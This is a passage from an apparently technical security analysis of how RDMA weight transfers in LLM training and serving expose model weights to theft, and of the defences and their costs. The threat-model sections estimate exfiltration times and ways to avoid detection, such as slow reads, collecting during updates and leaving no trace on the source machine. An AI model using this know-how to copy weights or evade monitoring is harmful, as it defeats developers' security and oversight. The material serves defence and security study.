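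A staged pull lets others read memory on twice as many machines as copying from replicas does, but it exposes far less of the model at any moment. vLLM's trainers handle one transformer block at a time, and the experts in one Kimi K2 block take about 30 GB. If the trainers in each of the eight pipeline stages still had one whole block in their buffers after an update, the buffers would hold 240 GB in total, or 12% of the model. The real figure is probably lower because the trainers pack the slices in smaller batches. The four replicas hold 8 TB of live weights that are readable all the time.

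An intruder who compromises one inference machine could get 8 of the replica's 32 shards, or about a quarter of the model. With a write-only push, the intruder has to break into at least three more machines to get the rest. If running replicas are sources, the intruder can try to read the missing 1.5 TB from them.

With a staged pull, the intruder has to wait for an update and then collect slices meant for other workers. In vLLM's engine, the trainer packs whatever slices a worker's plan describes, so a compromised worker could request more than its share, though the trainer's software could at least check the request. In prime-rl, the tensor table already gives workers the addresses of the trainers' arenas, and a worker can read the arenas without requesting each slice.

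The intruder would also have to copy the weights before the update ends. One machine's network cards need at least 5 seconds to receive 2 TB, and vLLM's whole update took 7.5 seconds. A compromised worker could make the trainers wait by delaying its completion signal, but a slower update might attract attention. It could instead collect different layers during successive updates. Because so few stored values change at each step, a copy assembled from neighbouring versions would be close to any one of them.

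### How long would it take to copy a replica?

A machine with eight network cards, each carrying 50 GB per second, can receive 400 GB per second:

2,000 GB ÷ 400 GB/s = 5 s

The four machines of a replica can together send 1,600 GB per second, so the reader's own network cards limit the transfer speed. A compromised machine that already holds a quarter of the model needs to read only the other 1.5 TB, which takes at least 3.75 seconds.

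Copying would probably take longer in practice, because ordinary inference traffic uses the same cards and the intruder has to put the data somewhere. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, and on an inference machine in this example, about 500 GB of that already holds weights. The intruder would have to move the stolen data to host memory or disk, or read and forward it in pieces.

The intruder still has to get the weights out of the data centre. A cluster's RDMA network normally connects only the machines inside it, so the data has to leave over an ordinary connection:

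| Outbound rate | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |

An FP8 copy would take half as long. NeMo-DCR's 87.5-minute transfer of a full checkpoint between two cloud regions falls within this range.

RDMA saves an intruder little total time, since the intruder can start sending data out before collecting all of it. But it shortens how long the source has to be available. After 5 seconds, the intruder may have a separate copy, and withdrawing the source's registration would no longer help.

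The volume of traffic might not reveal the theft either. One update in vLLM's test moved 7.9 TB, about four times the 2 TB a thief would need. An intruder could also read the weights at 1 GB per second, 0.25% of the machine's bandwidth, and finish in 33 minutes. Outbound traffic is easier to watch, because an inference service mostly sends text to its users, and 2 TB is an enormous amount of text.

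### Don't inference machines hold the weights anyway?

Someone who takes over an inference machine can copy its GPU memory locally, regardless of its network card's permissions. If the intruder got in through a flaw in the inference engine, the same flaw probably exists on every other machine in the replica. Reading those machines' memory over the network would then save the intruder some effort but wouldn't expose anything they couldn't already get.

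This objection is sound for a model that fits on one machine. In LMSYS's R-Fork test, DeepSeek-R1 runs on a single machine with eight H20s, so an intruder on that machine already has a full copy. The objection is also sound when the intruder controls the software that starts and updates every machine.

When a model spans many machines, each machine holds only part of it. In LMSYS's GLM-5 test, each replica covered 64 GPUs on eight machines, so one machine held only about an eighth of the model. An intruder who breaks into one machine may not be able to break into the rest, because a stolen password may work on only one machine, or a tampered container may run on only a few. But if the other machines' weights are readable from the first, access to that one machine may be enough to get the whole model.

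An intruder's machine may not need to hold any weights if it has a suitable network card on the same network and can pass as a new replica. Remote reading thus increases both the number of machines an intruder could use to steal the weights and the number they could steal them from.

Such a theft would also be harder to notice on the machine that supplies the weights than a local theft, which would require running a program there that security software might detect. In R-Fork's Mooncake version, the source runs no GPU code for a copy, so its process list, GPU load and application logs would look normal during the theft.

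The theft could leave other evidence. The reader has to obtain the addresses and keys, which may leave a record on an HTTP server or in ModelExpress, and network equipment can count the bytes transferred. But a record of a key request shows only that a machine could have read the weights, and the same keys work for many later reads while the registration lasts.

Automatic scaling adds sources, since each new ModelExpress replica becomes one after loading the weights. If the Kimi K2 service grew from 4 replicas to 40, the number of readable inference machines would grow from 16 to 160 without anyone deciding to make more machines readable. Every replica needs a copy of the weights under any design, but when replicas act as sources, each can also supply the model to others. A thief needs only one replica's worth of shards.

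The added risk is therefore largest when the model is spread across many machines, the intruder can break into only a few of them, and the control channel accepts the intruder's requests. The last condition is plausible for several of these systems because their authentication is weak or missing, as described above. Even if the control channel checks every caller properly, an intruder on an inference machine has that machine's identity, which may be enough to obtain a replica's keys.

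### Fewer copies on disk

Copying weights from replicas also removes some ways to steal a model, because new machines no longer need their own checkpoint. Replicas that do load from storage can share one copy. If ten replicas each downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 806 GiB checkpoint, they would transfer about 8 TiB in total. NVIDIA says ModelExpress can instead have one replica download the checkpoint to shared storage and the other nine load it from there.

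A checkpoint on disk is in some ways a better target for an attacker than a running replica. It holds the complete model in one place, while a running replica of a large model spreads the weights over many GPUs. It also survives a power loss, which erases GPU memory, and may end up in a backup or on a discarded drive. Anyone who can read the files can copy them without an RDMA card or a remote key.

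Removing copies from disk helps most when an operator would otherwise have kept one on every inference machine. If the machines already loaded the weights from a single well-protected store and kept no local copies, R-Fork would not remove any stored copies and would add copies that others can read.

### Advice on limiting copies

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), advised developers to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. Replica-to-replica copying follows this advice by reducing the number of stored checkpoints, but goes against it by making running replicas a source of weights for other machines. LMSYS says R-Fork's key idea is to let every SGLang instance act as a data storage centre for the others, and plans to use it for more kinds of tensors.

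An operator needs at least one copy of the weights for each replica of its service, but it can limit how many systems supply weights to other machines. Only the trainers do this in a write-only push, while every serving replica can with ModelExpress. For a service with hundreds of replicas, RAND's advice is easier to apply to the systems that supply weights than to the copies.

The more recent guidance from NVIDIA and vLLM on authentication and network isolation fits the access-control part of RAND's advice. One-sided reads make the monitoring part harder to satisfy, because the machine that holds the weights has no record of each read. An operator would have to monitor the network and the service that gives out the keys.

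### What closed laboratories use

The developers of the leading closed models have published little about how they send weights to their inference machines. Most detailed descriptions come from open-source projects and from companies that train or serve open models. Exceptions include ByteDance's paper on TensorHub, a system the company uses in production.

Other labs may use the same libraries. SemiAnalysis' *Mooncake*, a page from an industry research firm, claims that Mooncake carries production traffic for Moonshot AI's Kimi and at "many labs". It doesn't name the labs or distinguish between KV caches and weights. A lab that uses Mooncake only for KV caches wouldn't need to register its weights.

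A closed laboratory could also have changed the defaults, written its own transfer library, or kept training and serving on separate networks. The exposure table therefore can't show how many machines at a particular company have readable weights. To count them, an auditor would need the company's registration code, its rules for giving out keys, and a list of the machines that share the RDMA network.

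## Which design choices reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

Operators can keep fast weight updates without leaving live weights open to every connected machine. Most of the safer choices use more memory, are less convenient or add a few seconds. A step in RadixArk's run took 263 seconds, so each extra second that generation is paused would take up about 0.4% of such a step.

### Write-only permission on receivers

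In a push, the software on an inference GPU can grant remote writes and refuse remote reads and atomic operations. An intruder on one inference machine then can't fetch the replica's other shards over RDMA. The network card already checks permissions on every operation, so refusing reads shouldn't slow an update. The restriction has to cover every registration of the weights, since a single readable one exposes them.

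Corruption of the weights and theft from within the host remain possible.

The main drawback is that new replicas can no longer copy weights from running ones with one-sided reads. They have to load the weights from storage or use a method that involves the source, such as R-Fork's NCCL option. Based on NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V4-Pro test, that could add up to about six minutes to start-up. Training updates have no comparable drawback, since fabric-lib and WeightBridge, which came closest to their minimum transfer times, both push the weights.

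### Staging buffers in place of live weights

A pull needs some readable memory, but a small staging buffer is enough. Exposing only this buffer leaves far less data readable between updates than exposing the live weights, though an intruder can still collect the whole model as it passes through the buffer during an update.

Clearing the buffers afterwards would remove any data left in them. An H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB per second, so overwriting even 30 GB should take about 0.01 seconds.

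Staging uses GPU memory. vLLM's receiving buffers are outside the share of memory an operator assigns to the engine, so the operator has to size the buffers first and assign the engine less memory. vLLM also makes workers in the same position in different replicas synchronize their reads, because otherwise each replica would need its own buffer. Ray can now deliver data from a remote GPU into host memory, which would free the receiver's GPU buffer, but vLLM's engine doesn't use this yet.

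The extra copy takes little time. Copying a 62.5 GB shard within an H100 reads and writes each byte once, which should take about 0.04 seconds. WeightBridge stages weights on its receivers, and its Qwen3-30B update took only 0.03 seconds more than the minimum.

A running replica could also send weights to new ones through a staging buffer. The source would have to run code to fill the buffer, so this design would lose R-Fork's advantage of leaving the source undisturbed. But the source's software could then log, slow or refuse each copy.

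### Revoking access after each update

If trainers withdrew their registrations after each update, an intruder could read the memory only while an update was running. With a 263-second step and updates of 4 to 8 seconds, that is 1.5 to 3% of the time. Withdrawing the registrations would not affect any copy the intruder had already made.

Registering the memory again is the slow part, and it took LMSYS tens of seconds for a full copy. If a 32 GB shard took 20 seconds and the time grew in proportion to size, a 1 GB staging buffer would take about 0.6 seconds. A trainer could register the buffer while it finishes computing the step, which would avoid delaying generation. Prime Intellect's workers prepare their read requests once and reuse them at every update, so they would also have to prepare those requests again if the keys changed.

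Software can also leave the memory registered and change which operations a live queue pair accepts. This should be much quicker than registering the memory again, but it doesn't apply to Amazon's EFA, which is connectionless.

Replicas that act as sources need a different schedule because a new replica may request weights at any time. They could register their weights only when a request arrives. LMSYS reports that registration takes several seconds in R-Fork, a small addition to a start-up that takes more than a minute and a half.

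### A separate key for each peer

Software can register the same memory once for each peer, giving each its own key, so an operator can cut off one machine without disturbing the others. But a remote key normally works over any connection in the same protection domain, so other connected machines can use a leaked key unless each peer also has its own domain.

Separate keys reduce exposure most when they cover different data. In the Kimi K2 example, each inference machine needs 8 of the 32 shards. If the control service assigned each machine's position, rather than accepting the position the machine claims, and gave it keys for only those shards, one compromised machine could read only the quarter of the model it already holds.

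This works well for copying between replicas, where each new GPU needs exactly one existing shard. It works poorly for prime-rl, whose trainers put data for many workers in one arena and where every worker gets the addresses. vLLM's trainers already cut slices for particular workers, so they could put those slices in separately registered buffers, though this would use more GPU memory.

Registration time grows with the number of keys. At the rate assumed above, four registrations of a 1 GB buffer would take about 2.5 seconds, and four of a 32 GB shard would take about 80 seconds. If the keys last as long as the process, this delay occurs only at start-up.

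### Checking who asks for keys

An authenticated control channel stops an unapproved machine from posing as a new replica, and encryption stops an eavesdropper from copying the keys in transit. The server should authenticate the caller before it parses the message, which would also keep unauthenticated callers from exploiting flaws like those in vLLM's Mooncake integration.

The exchanges are small and mostly happen at start-up, so mutual TLS should add only milliseconds per connection. The main burden is issuing, renewing and revoking certificates or service accounts. The service also has to limit what each identity can request, in case an intruder takes over an approved worker.

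### Separating the networks

Trainers and the workers that generate attempts need a fast link, but other machines don't need to share it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes separate pools of GPUs for training and inference on a shared high-bandwidth interconnect. Poolside's reinforcement learning also runs several thousand containers at once, where the model edits and runs code. These containers don't need access to the RDMA network or the service that gives out keys.

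Poolside uses the same inference library for evaluations, reinforcement learning and serving customers. An operator that does this could still put customer-facing replicas on a separate network from the training workers, using InfiniBand partitions or virtual networks on Ethernet. An intruder who broke in through the public service would then have no RDMA route to the trainers or to unreleased weights. Transfers within each network would run at full speed.

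Customer-facing replicas need new weights only at a release, so they can use a slower path. Even NeMo-DCR's baseline transfer between cloud regions, which took 87.5 minutes, would be fast enough. The operator also loses some flexibility, because moving GPUs between the two groups would require network changes.

The training workers still need protection from one another, because they hold recent weights and exchange messages with the containers where the model's code runs.

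### Logging key requests

A log can't block a theft or record individual reads, so it is most useful when keys are short-lived. If the keys change at every update, each entry covers only a few minutes. With 128 inference GPUs and a 263-second step, one request per GPU per update would produce about 42,000 records a day, which is easy to store.

An operator can compare the log with byte counts from the network switches. The sharding plan fixes how much data each worker should receive. In the Kimi K2 example, a machine should receive about 0.5 TB per update, so one that collected all 2 TB would receive four times its share. KV caches and expert data on the same cards would make the comparison less exact.

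### Encryption in transit

An RDMA read request carries the memory address and remote key in its header. On an unencrypted network, someone who can capture packets may therefore obtain the keys as well as the weights. Network encryption prevents this. MACsec encrypts traffic between neighbouring Ethernet devices, while IPsec encrypts it between hosts and so also protects it inside the switches.

Encrypting traffic on the host or the network card doesn't stop a legitimate peer from reading, because the receiving host or card decrypts the request before it checks the remote key. An application could close this gap by encrypting each worker's slices separately before putting them in a staging buffer. A worker that read another's slices would then get data it couldn't use.

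How much encryption slows a transfer depends on where it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one processor core could encrypt about 13.9 GB per second. At that rate, a machine sending 400 GB per second would need about 29 cores, and the data would have to leave the direct path between GPU and network card. Network cards with built-in encryption avoid both problems. In the same tests, hardware encryption on NVLink reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18%, but a network card may behave differently.

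### GPU confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is using it. The workload runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's operator can't read it. NVIDIA extends this protection to GPUs by encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPUs and, on multi-GPU Blackwell systems, traffic between GPUs over NVLink. The weights in a data-centre GPU's high-bandwidth memory are protected by access controls but not encrypted.

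The hardware also provides attestation, a signed report that lets another machine check which software is running. A control service could require this report before giving out keys. Confidential computing would keep out a cloud administrator or a rogue machine posing as a replica. It wouldn't help against an intruder who exploits a flaw in the inference engine, because the engine runs inside the protected virtual machine and has to read the weights.

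**GPU confidential computing currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA.** NVIDIA (2025) lists the feature as incompatible and doesn't include it among those it might enable later. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai reported in June 2026 that the block still applied. Data sent to another machine therefore has to travel from the GPU to its host, across the network, and from the receiving host to its GPU. Between host and GPU, it passes through bounce buffers, areas of shared memory that hold only encrypted data. With GPUDirect RDMA off, GPU memory holds no copies that other machines can read.

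The detour slows host-to-GPU copies. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured 11.3 GB per second on a B300 with confidential mode on and 55.5 with it off. An H200 reached 10.0 with it on. Several processes copying at once on the B300 together reached 34.2, because the limit applies to each CUDA context, a program's working session on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found no gain from extra threads, but they tested only within a single context.

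These rates allow a rough estimate for transfers that the earlier sections described:

| Transfer | Data per receiving GPU | Normal time | Confidential, one context | Confidential, several processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 update in prime-rl | 110 GB | 3.9 s (measured) | 12.5 s | 4.7 s |
| Kimi K2 update in BF16, minimum | 62.5 GB | 1.25 s | 6.2 s | 1.8 s |
| KV cache for a median agent turn | 5.5 GB | 0.11 s | 0.55 s | 0.16 s |

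The last two columns use the H200 and B300 rates respectively. Their figures hold only if copying and network transfer overlap fully and the network card loses no speed, even though programs can't pin host memory for the GPU in confidential mode. Ordinary software could be much slower. In Yin and Wang's tests, a default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model in this mode, while a version that spread the copying over contexts prepared in advance took 8.4 seconds.

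Weight updates are also a smaller problem than the data that trainers and multi-machine replicas exchange between machines throughout each step. Without GPUDirect RDMA, all this traffic would have to pass through host memory, and neither team measured how much that would slow it down. Confidential mode is therefore most practical for a replica that fits in one machine. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for Kimi K2 in FP8.

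Within one machine, the measured cost depends heavily on the software:

| Workload | GPUs | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, SGLang as shipped | 1 B200 | 34–39% less throughput |
| Dense model, patched SGLang | 1 B200 | About 1% less |
| Mixture-of-experts model, tuned SGLang | 8 B200s | About 3% less |
| Dense model, vLLM defaults | 1 B300 | 21% less |
| Dense model, vLLM with one setting changed | 1 B300 | 9% less |
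| Training in BF16 | 8 B200s | Steps 11–13% longer |
| Training a dense model in FP8 | 8 B200s | Steps 24% longer |

The changed vLLM setting turns off asynchronous scheduling, which normally overlaps copying with computation. This slows vLLM even without confidential mode, and confidential mode accounts for only about 1 of the 9 points. Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, so they have a reason to favour low figures, but they also published the poor results. Most of Yin and Wang's numbers come from single runs.

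Confidential mode also restricts how operators divide a machine. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for GPU Operator 26.3.1 require every GPU on a host to use the mode. A virtual machine that needs several GPUs must take all of those on the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study, found that most of the GPU-side components were closed or undocumented, so outside experts can check only part of the design.

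NVIDIA plans to avoid the bounce buffers with TDISP, a protocol that lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device directly into its protected environment. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the processor and GPU must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to work once the network card supports TDISP as well, but the necessary hardware and drivers weren't yet available for their system. Once GPUDirect RDMA works, the earlier choices about permissions and keys would matter again, because a trusted card would still carry out any read with a valid key.

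Larger protected systems may reduce the need for network transfers. The Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one protected NVLink domain, enough to hold a 32-GPU replica. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor, reports a "Confidential Bare Metal" mode for Grace Blackwell systems, in which customers must build and harden the host's software themselves. NVIDIA would have to confirm how that mode affects RDMA.

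### How CloakLM hides the weights

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, try to make stolen memory hard to interpret. They trust the machine that serves the model and its software, but not the hardware around it. Their attacker can be in one of three positions:

- **Another host or virtual machine** in the same infrastructure reaches the GPU's memory over a management network, or through a modified driver that uses idle PCIe capacity.
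- **Another customer's GPU** on the same fabric reads memory over NVLink or RDMA.
- **Someone with physical access** attaches a device that records PCIe traffic or reads the GPU's memory.

Jain and colleagues assume that all three get raw bytes without the records that show which tensor is where. Normally this hardly hinders the attacker, because inference engines store weights in long, orderly runs. CloakLM breaks up that order in three tiers:

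| Tier | What the software does | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic shaping | Sends harmless reads and writes to fill idle capacity | Start-up 9 to 36 s longer for models of 8 to 30 billion parameters |
| Weight shuffling | Loads layers in random order, so their virtual addresses no longer follow the model's structure | Negligible |
| Physical page remapping | Scatters each tensor over 2 MB pages in GPU memory, at start-up and optionally again later | 1.6 to 3.0 s per shuffle |

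The experiments used L40S GPUs with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Qwen 3 30B. For Llama, page remapping cut the share of address ranges with contiguous physical pages from 91% to 2%.

The first attack started from a dump of GPU memory. The attacker knew the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair, and tried different orders of the contiguous memory segments until the output matched. With vLLM's normal layout, this rebuilt 11 GB of weights, or 16 Llama layers, in about eight hours. The same attack could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time when CloakLM was used.

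For the second attack, Jain and colleagues recorded transfers in software and replayed them as simulated PCIe traffic. Without a defence, they reconstructed a small image classifier exactly. Weight shuffling alone reduced the reconstructed model's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, chance level for two classes. Traffic shaping slowed the extraction of 48 GB from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

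Generation did not slow measurably in normal operation. End-to-end performance stayed stable with one page shuffle every 1,500 iterations and fell with more frequent shuffles.

The memory-dump result is weaker than it sounds because the attacker only tried reordering the pages. A 2 MB page holds about a million BF16 weights, so a more careful attacker could look for statistical patterns that link pages from the same matrix. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy.

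### Would CloakLM stop an RDMA read?

CloakLM's threat model includes unauthorized reads over RDMA, but neither experiment tested one. An RDMA reader doesn't see memory in its physical order. It asks for a virtual address, and the network card uses its translation table to find the right page. **A reader with a valid key therefore gets each tensor back in order, however widely CloakLM has scattered its pages.**

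Weight shuffling changes the order of the layers, but an intruder on an inference worker can restore it using information the worker already has, such as prime-rl's tensor table. Shuffling might slow someone who has a key but not the table, though they would still get each tensor intact.

Traffic shaping could slow RDMA reads, but it would also slow the operator's own updates. CloakLM relies on PCIe being mostly idle after start-up, but a weight update at 50 GB per second uses most of an H100's PCIe link. The operator would have to pause CloakLM's dummy traffic for each update, which is when a staging buffer holds useful data.

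Periodic remapping also conflicts with long-lived registrations. If CloakLM moved the pages after registration, the card's table would no longer match their new locations, so the software would probably have to register them again. Remapping once before registration avoids this. CloakLM may still help against memory dumps and PCIe recording, but restricting permissions and keys does more against a connected reader.

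### How much speed do the safer choices lose?

| Choice | Measured | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Write-only receivers | Up to 6 minutes longer to start a replica without copying from another | No slowdown of updates |
| Staging buffers | WeightBridge took 0.18 s against a minimum of 0.15 s | 0.04 s to copy a 62.5 GB shard |
| Revocation | Tens of seconds to register a full copy | 0.6 s per GB of buffer, partly hidden by training |
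| Key for each peer | – | 2.5 s at start-up for four keys to a 1 GB buffer |
| Authenticated control channel | – | Milliseconds per connection |
| Network separation | 87.5 minutes to send a trillion-parameter model between regions | No slowdown within each network |
| Logging | – | 42,000 records a day |
| Confidential computing | About 1 to 39% of serving throughput in one machine | GLM-5.2 update takes 4.7 to 12.5 s, not 3.9 s |
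| CloakLM | 1.6 to 3.0 s per shuffle, and a longer start-up | Slower updates while dummy traffic runs |

Replacing the NCCL broadcast saved 46 seconds per update in LMSYS's Kimi K2 test and 82 seconds in Prime Intellect's GLM-5.2 test. Confidential mode would cancel only about a tenth of Prime Intellect's saving, even by the slower estimate. Revoking access to live weights after each update would mean registering a full copy again for the next one, which could cancel perhaps 20 of the 46 seconds LMSYS saved, so revocation suits small staging buffers better.
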